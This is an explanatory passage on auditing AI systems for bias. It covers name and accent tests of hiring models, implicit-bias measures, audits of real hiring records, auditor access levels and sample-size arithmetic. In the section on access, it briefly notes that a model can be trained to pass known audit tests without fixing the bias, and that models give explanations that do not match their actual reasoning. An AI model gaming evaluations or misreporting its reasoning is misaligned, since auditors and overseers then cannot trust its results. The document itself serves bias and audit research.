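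They then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders. Each version had a name drawn at random from 20 that the team had selected from North Carolina's voter file because they strongly signalled the group. It also had matching pronouns and one of three similar Texas universities, chosen without regard to race or gender. To check that the models recognised the intended groups, the team asked them to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

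Next, each model read the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript, summarised the candidate, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The team estimated the average difference in rating between groups, treating the eight versions of each application as a cluster because ratings of near-identical applications are not independent.

The eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones. They also generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the white ones, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

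GPT-3.5's ratings of the unaltered applications could not have shown on their own whether it was biased, because gaps between groups could reflect real differences in qualifications. The direction of the gap also depends on the cut-off an employer chooses. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score of 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4, and there was hardly any difference at a cut-off of 3.

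Some auditors ask a model for a yes or no instead of a rating. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to advance a candidate to a phone interview. They wrote four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real US job advertisements, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

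Only pairs in which the two candidates receive different answers carry information about the gap. GPT-3.5 accepted just the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, these disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test compares the actual split with chance:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

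This figure would exceed 3.84 by chance only about one time in twenty, so the names clearly affected GPT-3.5's answers. But the model still gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs.

A model can give different answers to the same application because models normally generate text partly at random. An auditor can repeat each call and average the results, or switch the randomness off. Gao and colleagues switched it off, along with the step-by-step reasoning that some of the newer models can do before answering. These settings make the experiment easy to reproduce, but a real screening product may use different ones.

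### Which way hiring models lean

GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only one of the 14 models to favour white names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results do not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, and two showed no clear gap. The table gives the gaps in callback rates for five of the models, in percentage points.

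| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest gaps were outside this group, where Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues copied the design of a field experiment which found that 108 large US companies favoured white names by 1.6 points. Most of the newer models therefore have smaller racial gaps than those companies, and in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues consider a gap in either direction unacceptable, because it means the screener does not treat applicants equally.

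They suggest that developers' later training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from raw text, pushed models from favouring white and male candidates to favouring Black and female ones. That is plausible, but the evidence for the earlier preference comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, which was given invented profiles and asked for a one-word answer. When Gaebler and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, perhaps in a later version, on real teaching applications and asked for a written summary, it favoured women and minority candidates. I would not put much weight on a trend that depends on which task an auditor chose.

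*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women outside the United States too. It tested five models in a Japanese context, and female-named candidates scored 0.16 points higher on average than identically qualified male-named ones. The effect size (the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences) was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama result is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

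Auditors can reach opposite conclusions about a model's gender bias depending on whether they ask it about hiring or pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the same résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. Averaged over the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, but most of the models offered women less money, with an overall gap of under three cents on the dollar.

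Other experiments have found strong preferences for white and male names. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had three language models rank résumés. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time, and never favoured Black male names over white male ones. These were retrieval systems, which rank documents by how well they match a query, whereas the models in the experiments discussed earlier gave a verdict on each candidate. Employers could use either kind of system, so it isn't safe to generalise that language models favour women or that they favour men.

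### The same script in different voices

In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), Allison Koenecke, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, says that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores job applicants' recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related grounds.

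An auditor can test a model for accent bias by having people with different accents read the same script and asking the model to score each recording. Because the words are identical, any difference in score must come from the voice or the recording. Researchers at the University of Washington ran this kind of experiment on models from Google and OpenAI, covering both job interviews and tests. The models scored American and British speakers higher than Chinese and Nigerian speakers (Schlosser 2026, *Accent bias*).

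Recordings of real people are realistic, but two speakers never match as closely as two copies of a résumé. They differ in pitch, pace and fluency, and perhaps in microphone quality. Paired housing testers had the same problem. Auditors can reduce the effect of these differences by recording several speakers for each accent and checking that scores differ more between accents than among speakers who share one.

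Auditors can also repeat the test on a second set of recordings. *VIBE* (2026) first measured accent bias with recordings of people reading the same paragraph, then with another collection that had 24 speakers, different first languages and more varied sentences. The models ranked in much the same order of bias on both, with a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. The size of the bias depended heavily on the task, so a gap measured on one task is a poor guide to its size on another, even for the same model. On the second collection, the average bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates.

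The purpose of the score also matters. A test of spoken English can reasonably take account of pronunciation, at least where it affects how easily others understand the speaker. In most job interviews, it is hard to see why the same answer should score lower in a Nigerian accent. The right fix depends on whether the model transcribes some speakers incorrectly or transcribes them correctly and still gives them lower scores. An auditor can tell these apart by checking the model's transcripts and then having it score an accurate transcript without the sound. If the gap disappears when the model transcribes everyone correctly, better speech recognition should fix most of it.

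### Explicit and implicit bias

A model can refuse to endorse a stereotype when asked about it directly and still rely on it elsewhere. Researchers describe this with a distinction from psychology. Explicit bias is what a person will report, and social norms restrain it, whereas implicit bias works automatically and may contradict what the person says (*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) reviews both). For models, the terms refer to kinds of test and don't imply an unconscious mind. In an explicit test, researchers ask the model for a judgement about a named group, such as whether women are worse at science. In an implicit test, they give it some other task and infer the association from the result.

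The line between correspondence experiments and implicit tests is not sharp. Gerszberg and colleagues call a test implicit when a name suggests the candidate's gender, and explicit when the application states pronouns. By that definition, most correspondence experiments are implicit tests.

Dialect is a useful cue because a text can suggest a speaker's race without mentioning it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave speakers of African American English lower employability scores than speakers of standard American English, according to a summary in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025). Later tests of other dialects had similar results. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025), from the German broadcaster DW, reports that models attached stereotypes to dialect speakers in nearly all tests. A Dalhousie University study found that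 models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). These tests show that dialect affects the models' outputs, but not necessarily because it suggests race. A model may also treat dialect as a sign of informality or little schooling.

The most common implicit test adapts the Implicit Association Test. In the original, people sort words into categories, and psychologists measure how much longer they take when the pairings go against a stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the model labels each word on a list with one of two groups. The score is

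share of the first kind of word given the stereotyped label + share of the second kind given the stereotyped label − 1

Suppose a model must label words about home and careers with either "Julia" or "Ben". If it gives "Julia" to eight of ten home words and "Ben" to seven of ten career words, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the model followed the stereotype every time. Models that showed little bias on explicit tests have shown consistent bias on this test.

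A high score can come from a strong association or from a weak but consistent one, because the model has to choose one of the two labels for every word. If it gives "Julia" a probability of only 51% for each of the ten home words, and always returns the likelier label, it will assign "Julia" to all ten. Auditors could tell a strong association from a weak one by looking at the probabilities behind each choice, where the developer reveals them, or by allowing "neither" as an answer.

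In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they respond, rather than the responses themselves. They counted the tokens (words or fragments of words) a model used on each task, much as psychologists measure people's response times. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens when a pairing went against the usual association than when it agreed with it.

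Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on the race and gender tests, using more tokens when the pairing fitted the stereotype. Lee and Lai link this to its safety mechanisms, which may make it reason at greater length about sensitive material. Extra tokens can therefore reflect either a difficult pairing or caution around sensitive material, and an auditor needs to read the reasoning to find out which.

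These associations matter in practice if they affect decisions. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2026) used puzzles with a single correct answer and found that models solved them more accurately when the answer fitted a gender stereotype. The puzzles come in stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and neutral versions with the same structure, so this is good evidence that an association can distort reasoning.

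Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* and found implicit bias in all of them, most strongly over race. Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Those tasks were also staged, so the study links results on one test to results on another, not to the treatment of patients. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias in this study, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that it did in some models.

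### Is the gap about race, and does it depend on the wording?

One objection to these audits is that names signal social class as well as race. Auditors usually respond by using many names, as Gaebler and colleagues did with 20 per group. This stops one unusual name from driving the result, but it cannot remove a connotation that all the names in a group share. Choosing the names that signal race most strongly may make the problem worse if those names are also more common in poorer families.

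A better defence is to use the rest of the application to give the model direct evidence of the candidate's background, so that it has less need to infer it from a name. In the Texas experiment, all eight versions of an application had the same jobs and interview answers, and a university from the same short list. An auditor could also choose names from richer and poorer families within each race, then see whether the gap follows race or class. The solution is simpler for gender. Gerszberg and colleagues put "(she/her)" or "(he/him)" after gender-neutral names, and found that the models still favoured women in hiring.

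The objection that a name can suggest poverty as well as race matters less to applicants than to whoever has to explain or repair the model. If the model marks Lakisha down for either reason, she still loses the interview. But if the reason is poverty, training the model to ignore race would not solve the problem, and a lawyer might struggle to call the result race discrimination.

A more serious difficulty is that small changes to a prompt's wording can change a model's answers. Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate their prompt into another language and back, producing four versions with different vocabulary. They also left out the written summary, removed the interviews, and moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. In another version, they told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The gaps persisted in every version and varied only modestly,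 but the team ran these checks only on GPT-3.5.

Auditors of image generators can reword their prompts to check whether a result depends on the wording. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces from eight models, with prompts that asked for a happy person, a sad person and so on. Prompts for negative emotions produced more male-looking faces. The pattern held when the team used near-synonyms, such as "unhappy" for "sad", and when they prompted the Chinese models in Chinese, so it does not depend on one English word.

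Rewording the prompts can rule out the possibility that a result depends on phrasing, but not that it depends on the task. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking a model to explain its decision cut the share of candidates it hired by between 15% and 40%, depending on the prompt and the set of names. The two results for GPT-3.5 point in opposite directions, even though Gaebler and colleagues had shown that theirs was robust to rewording. Auditors should therefore publish the gap for every prompt and task, since an average could hide the fact that a model favours different groups in different settings.

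### From a staged gap to harm in use

A gap in a staged task harms nobody until someone uses the model for a similar decision. Realistic material makes the task more like a real decision. The Texas applications and interviews were real, for example. But as far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate candidates, so the experiment shows what would happen if an employer built a screening tool like theirs.

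In an experiment by Wilson's group, 528 people chose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems that had different degrees of racial bias. Their choices showed little bias when they had no suggestions, but mirrored the AI's bias when they did. Although this was again a simulation, it gives strong reason to doubt that adding a human reviewer makes a biased model safe. Employers already use AI to screen candidates. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of AI screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination.

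A staged test can also miss harm, since a name test that finds no gap shows only that the name made no difference. A model that deleted names and pronouns before reading an application would show no gap, but it could still penalise a group through remaining cues, such as a dialect or a job that mostly women do. When Gaebler and colleagues removed the obvious cues from the real applications, they could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the text, and the differences between groups' ratings changed little.

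### Auditing from an organisation's own records

An organisation's records show what happened to real applicants at each stage, so auditors don't have to imagine how an employer might use a model. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. Its staff turn an employer's requirements into search terms, query a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns, and send the employer a shortlist. The records cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

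The audit followed candidates from registration to hiring and calculated impact ratios between groups along the way. Overall, men and women fared about equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting results differed from this overall pattern when split by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
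|---|---|---|---|
| Pays under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pays €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pays over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. Two of these ratios fall below the four-fifths threshold, as does the ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55 compared with men of the same age. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency matched women with lower-paying vacancies than men, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

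Some of these figures need caution. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the salary figures must leave out many records. The significance tests also treat each entry as independent, although one person can appear in many entries, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Candidates over 55 are almost completely missing, though they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell counts this as a finding of exclusion, but acknowledges that a rule for cleaning the data could have removed them. Because so few appear, such a rule seems to me a more likely cause than prejudice.

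The records also cannot show who or what caused the gaps. They contain no information on candidates' skills or experience, and the agency did not record which search terms its staff used. TalentClue let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody logged whether they did. TalentClue also did not disclose its ranking method to the agency or the auditors. The women's lower rates could therefore come from differences between candidates, from the platform or from the staff. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges this and treats the gaps as risks to investigate, not as the proven effect of any one component.

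Records from a company that sells screening software make it easier to isolate the algorithm's effect. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, which could not veto the research. The company's models recommended or rejected applicants based on how they played online games. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90 that easily passes the four-fifths rule.

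But employers hire for particular jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. As in Barcelona, the combined figure had hidden the disparities. Here too, the data are incomplete, because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race.

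Because pymetrics had stored the results of the games, the team could also run every applicant through every model, including those for jobs the person had never applied for. Each applicant would have received at least one recommendation. But 4% of those who applied for ten positions were rejected for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues made the same comparison with data from the field experiment on 108 large US companies. There, applicants were rejected everywhere at almost exactly the rate expected if employers decided independently. A correspondence experiment can therefore show whether rejections cluster, but not how employers reached their decisions or what part algorithms played.

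In principle, records can also show whether decisions were right. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS because it matched scores to later arrests. Neither hiring audit could do the same. Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work. Better records would solve only part of this problem, because an employer learns how well its recruits perform but not how the people it rejected would have done. To measure wrongful rejections, it would have to hire some of the candidates its software had turned down.

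## How much access and data does a bias audit need?

To measure a gap between groups, an auditor mainly needs many realistic cases and the system's answers to them. Seeing inside the model helps more with explaining a gap or looking for rare failures. Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get, partly because they have different kinds of audit in mind.

### What each level of access can show

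*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of access beyond the black-box access that most outside auditors have. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible answer. White-box access covers the whole trained model, including its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for an input). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built the system and how people use it.

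| What the auditor gets | A question about bias it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Does the model recommend one group less often? |
| Scores or probabilities | Does a name lower an applicant's chances even when the final answer stays the same? |
| Weights and activations | Which parts of the model respond to the name? |
| Training data | Could the gap come from who appears in the data, or how? |
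| Documents, code and logs | Did the developer know about the gap, and how do customers use the scores? |

More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that developers can train very different models from the same data, so neither the data nor the training method shows how a particular model behaves. They therefore consider black-box access to the trained model the minimum for any audit. But a model's outputs don't show what its developer intended, which American law often takes into account.

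Information about how a system is used can matter more than access to the model's internals. Cen and Alur doubt that an audit of selection rates needs more than black-box access, as long as the auditor knows what mix of people the system will assess. In the Barcelona hiring audit, the auditors would probably have learned more from a log of staff search terms than from any model's weights.

Access also includes time and help from the developer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standard levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. These levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities, so they may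 not suit bias audits.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that sending a model inputs and reading its outputs is not enough for an audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also can't separate the model from any filters around it, which makes it hard to say what needs repair. Asking a language model to explain its decision is little help, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

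With white-box access, auditors can use software to calculate which changes to an input would most alter the output, and use this to search for failures. They can also look for stronger evidence that a bias is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only show that it didn't do so in the cases tried. If a classifier trained on the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers this way.

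This reasoning doesn't work for every kind of bias. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They trained some of these models to hide each student's group from a second network, which tried to guess it from the models' activations. The second network did hardly better than chance, yet on an online maths platform the gap in the models' accuracy between poorer students and others barely changed. A model can therefore serve one group worse without any detectable record of who belongs to it. A model may also encode an applicant's race without using it in its decisions.

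Casper and colleagues argue convincingly for white-box access to find rare failures or trace a cause. Their argument is weaker for measuring an average gap, because most of the white-box methods they survey search for the worst case. They disagree with Cen and Alur less than the two papers' titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also accept that black-box audits can miss problems.

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is probably the most valuable trade secret behind a commercial model. Charnock and colleagues note that even probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that auditors who work for several companies might carry know-how between them. Training data and usage records can contain personal information, and supervising auditors takes staff time. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.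 But How Much?* that people have used even black-box access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model.

Casper and colleagues answer that companies can run an auditor's tests on their own servers without letting anyone copy the weights. They can also admit auditors to secure rooms and bind them to confidentiality, as financial auditors already are. These safeguards look adequate for a few vetted auditors but do much less for uninvited researchers, who would need the company's approval first. Deeper access could also expose flaws and create legal liability, which gives companies a less respectable reason to resist it.

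Charnock and colleagues warn that limits on how often outsiders can query a public product may prevent them from reaching statistically significant results. Raising those limits for auditors would be a small concession for companies because it would expose nothing inside the model. Companies would still have to guard against people copying the model through repeated queries.

### An experiment with access, queries and computing power

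Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can substitute for another. They trained 1,650 small neural networks, each on its own synthetic dataset. Each network took five numbers, one of which marked the person's group, and answered yes or no. To produce a wide range of demographic parity gaps, they rewarded some networks during training for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it. They then measured each network's gap on 10,000 cases to get a reliable answer to check the audits against.

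The auditor in this experiment was another neural network, called a probe. It received a batch of queries, half from each group, along with a classifier's responses, and estimated the gap. The probe learned from 1,155 classifiers whose gaps it was given, and the team tested it on 253 others. They varied three resources:

- **Queries:** 4, 10, 50 or 100 per batch.
- **Computing power:** probes with between 500 and 200,000 adjustable numbers (parameters).
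- **Access:** five levels, from the yes-or-no answer alone, through the raw score, to all three of the classifier's hidden layers.

They ran each combination 64 times and recorded how far the estimates were from the true gap on average.

| Change | Reduction in average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Larger probe | 2 to 10 |
| More queries (with 10,000 or more parameters) | 4 to 10 |
| More access | 1 to 3 |

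With 4 or 10 queries, access improved the estimate by only 1 to 2 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. Access matters more for checking whether the responses a company reports are authentic.

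The result for queries is more convincing than the one for computing power, because an auditor can estimate this gap with almost no computing by subtracting one group's average from the other's. At 100 queries the probe had to process 5,450 numbers, and the smallest probes passed them through layers only one unit wide. Some of the benefit of a larger probe therefore came from the method, and another method might not need a large probe. The reported errors are also lower than an auditor should expect, because they come from the best of the 64 runs. A real auditor also usually wouldn't have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from.

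Experiments on small synthetic classifiers can't show how many queries an audit of a large language model needs. A language model takes in open-ended text, infers a person's group from names or dialect, and may change its answer when the wording changes. Access to its internals might also help in ways this experiment couldn't test, such as finding the prompts where the gap is widest. The reason that access helped so little should still apply to large models, because averaging outputs works the same way whatever model produced them. But the experiment's figures should not be used to set access rules for large models.

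### How many cases are enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of declaring a gap when there is none. If the selection rates are p₁ and p₂ and every case is independent, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

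The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell 50% from 40%, an auditor needs

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 384.2

or 385 cases per group. To tell 50% from 48%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.0004 = 9,792

or about 9,800 per group. A gap one-fifth the size needs about 25 times as many cases. This also puts the 100 queries in the synthetic experiment into perspective. With 50 per group and rates near 50%, simple subtraction would typically miss the true gap by about 8 points.

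An auditor with only 385 cases per group would detect a real 2-point gap about 9% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the system is fair. Cen and Alur connect this to the burden of proof. If an audit presumes that a system complies until the data show otherwise, the company benefits from handing over as little data as possible. It has a reason to provide more if it must show that any gap is below a set limit. The company should probably bear the burden of proof when it holds the records.

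### Pairs, repeated calls and better-chosen queries

Pairing can reduce these numbers dramatically. In a correspondence experiment, differences between applicants cancel out. If D is the share of pairs that receive different answers and d is the gap, the number of pairs needed is about

n = 7.84 × (D − d²) / d²

In one of the hiring experiments, GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, so D, the share of pairs with different answers, was about 0.06. At that rate, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 1,170 pairs, or 2,340 answers, compared with 19,600 answers from unpaired applicants. Auditors of real records can't use pairs this way unless they can run altered copies of the cases through the system.

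Calling a model repeatedly with the same prompt helps less, because it reduces only the noise from the model's randomness, not the noise from the choice of questions. Miller (2024) separates these two sources of noise in a score in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) does the same for paired differences. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four calls per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of calls can cut it by more than two-thirds.

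Calling the model four times per application would reduce the applications needed from 385 to about 193 per group, but raise the number of calls to about 770. Repeating calls is worthwhile when applications are scarce, but new applications are better when calls are expensive. Counting every call as an independent case would be a mistake, because on the same assumptions, ten calls on each of 39 applications give 390 answers but only as much information as 98 independent cases.

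An auditor needs much less data if the developer reveals the model's probability of answering "yes". One call then provides as much information as repeating the same question endlessly, and the required sample falls from 385 to about 128. This works only when the model answers immediately, without reasoning first. Miller advises against turning off the model's randomness instead, as some hiring audits do. The model would then always give its likelier answer, so a name that lowers an applicant's chance from 90% to 60% would have no visible effect, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% would change the answer from yes to no.

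More cases also can't correct for a peculiar prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations in which one language model grades text. Standard errors that ignored the choice of grading model and prompt wording were 53% to 70% too small. Adding data made the confidence intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around a result specific to one set-up. It is better to split a fixed number of model calls among several prompt wordings than to use one wording for all of them.

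Auditors can further reduce the number of queries by choosing each batch based on the answers so far. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two small stand-in models that both fit the answers already collected, one with as large a gap as possible and the other with as small a gap as possible. The auditor then queries the real system on the cases where the two models differ most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

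They measured the gap between groups in how well a system ranks cases, and aimed to estimate it with an average error below 0.02. On a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased, their method needed 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for an ordinary balanced sample. On GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's professions from biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. The GPT-4.1-mini result is the better guide to a real audit. At a looser target of 0.05, the reduction on that model was much smaller, from 212 queries to 148. The method also needs a large pool of cases for which the auditor already knows the right answers and people's groups.

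### Many groups and many tests

The sample sizes apply to each group separately. An audit of eight intersectional subgroups, two sexes by four races, needs 385 independent cases from each, or 3,080 in total, to detect 10-point gaps between any two of them. If a subgroup makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor needs a random sample of about 19,250 applicants to get 385 cases from it. Staged tests avoid this problem because the auditor creates the cases. In real records, people's groups are often missing, which makes the problem worse. On the maths platform that Dang and colleagues studied, 71% of students had no recorded socioeconomic status.

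Small samples can also make gaps look bigger than they are. Dang and colleagues used a measure of unequal accuracy that can't be negative, so random noise tends to push it up. They calculated it separately for 195 maths skills, comparing poorer pupils with others. The median gap was 0.029, but it was still 0.018 when they shuffled the group labels at random, so chance could account for much of the typical gap.

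Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. Dang and colleagues ran 44 tests in their main audit. Even if there were no bias, a 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 90% if the tests were independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 44 tests, this raises the number of cases needed per group from 385 to about 820.

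Dang and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported findings. In data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, all four models seemed to have significant age gaps, but none of these gaps remained significant after the correction. The gender gaps remained significant for three of the four models.

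A correction for multiple tests can only account for the tests an auditor declares. Dang and colleagues repeated the Open University audit with different definitions of a correct answer. Before correction, the gender gap was significant for every model when a score of 40 or 70 counted as correct, but for no model when the cut-off was 60. An auditor could try all three definitions, publish only the most striking result, and truthfully report a single significant test. Auditors should therefore choose the groups, measures and cut-offs before they see the results, and publish every comparison they make.

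## How far does an audit result carry to later versions and other uses?

An audit tests particular models with particular inputs on a particular date. People who rely on it usually want to know about later versions or broader uses. The provider may have changed the model since the test. An overall figure may hide differences between jobs, and real prompts may contain details that the test prompts left out. The decision may also now involve several models, when the auditor tested only one.

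### The same model name, a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit three times to find out how long its results would hold. A language model received a short pitch for a start-up and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed fixed while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins, such as White American, French or Roma. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or lower-ranked ones in the same countries. Each model judged each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

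Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, in October 2026, he tested six models again and added five new pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months and covered five providers.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available to Facchini. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and it gave different results. On average, it offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The effect size (d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the amounts) fell from 0.47 to 0.37. An advantage for French names over White American ones, which had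 a d of 0.30 in the first round, disappeared.

The prompts were identical, so their wording can't explain the change. Ordinary variation between runs is also an unlikely explanation for the elite gap, because its d was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later. The evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any single effect. A joint test of nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, but no individual change was significant when Facchini treated the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample and corrected for nine tests. The 2025 audit no longer described GPT-4.1 accurately, but the data aren't enough to establish which of its findings no longer held.

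The preference for elite universities persisted in all 16 runs that used the original pitch, across every provider. Elite education is not a protected attribute, and an investor might have good reasons to value it. Facchini chose it because the effect was large enough to track over time. All 16 runs also favoured female founders, which is more relevant to an audit of discrimination.

### What happens when a successor takes over

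A company whose model disappears usually moves to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each original model with its successor.

| Provider | Elite gap, original | Elite gap, successor | d, original | d, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

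The two measures often conflict. Mistral's successor had a smaller gap in euros than the original but more than twice the effect size, because the amounts it offered varied much less. An auditor who published only one measure could report either an improvement or a deterioration, depending on the measure. After correction for all the comparisons between successors and originals, only DeepSeek's change in the elite gap was statistically significant. For three of the providers, the original and the successor were also tested a year apart, so the effect of changing models can't be separated from the effect of testing at a different time.

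The bias in DeepSeek's new model also showed up more in which founders got funded and less in how much they received. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one did so 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the gap between elite founders and others fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who retested only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

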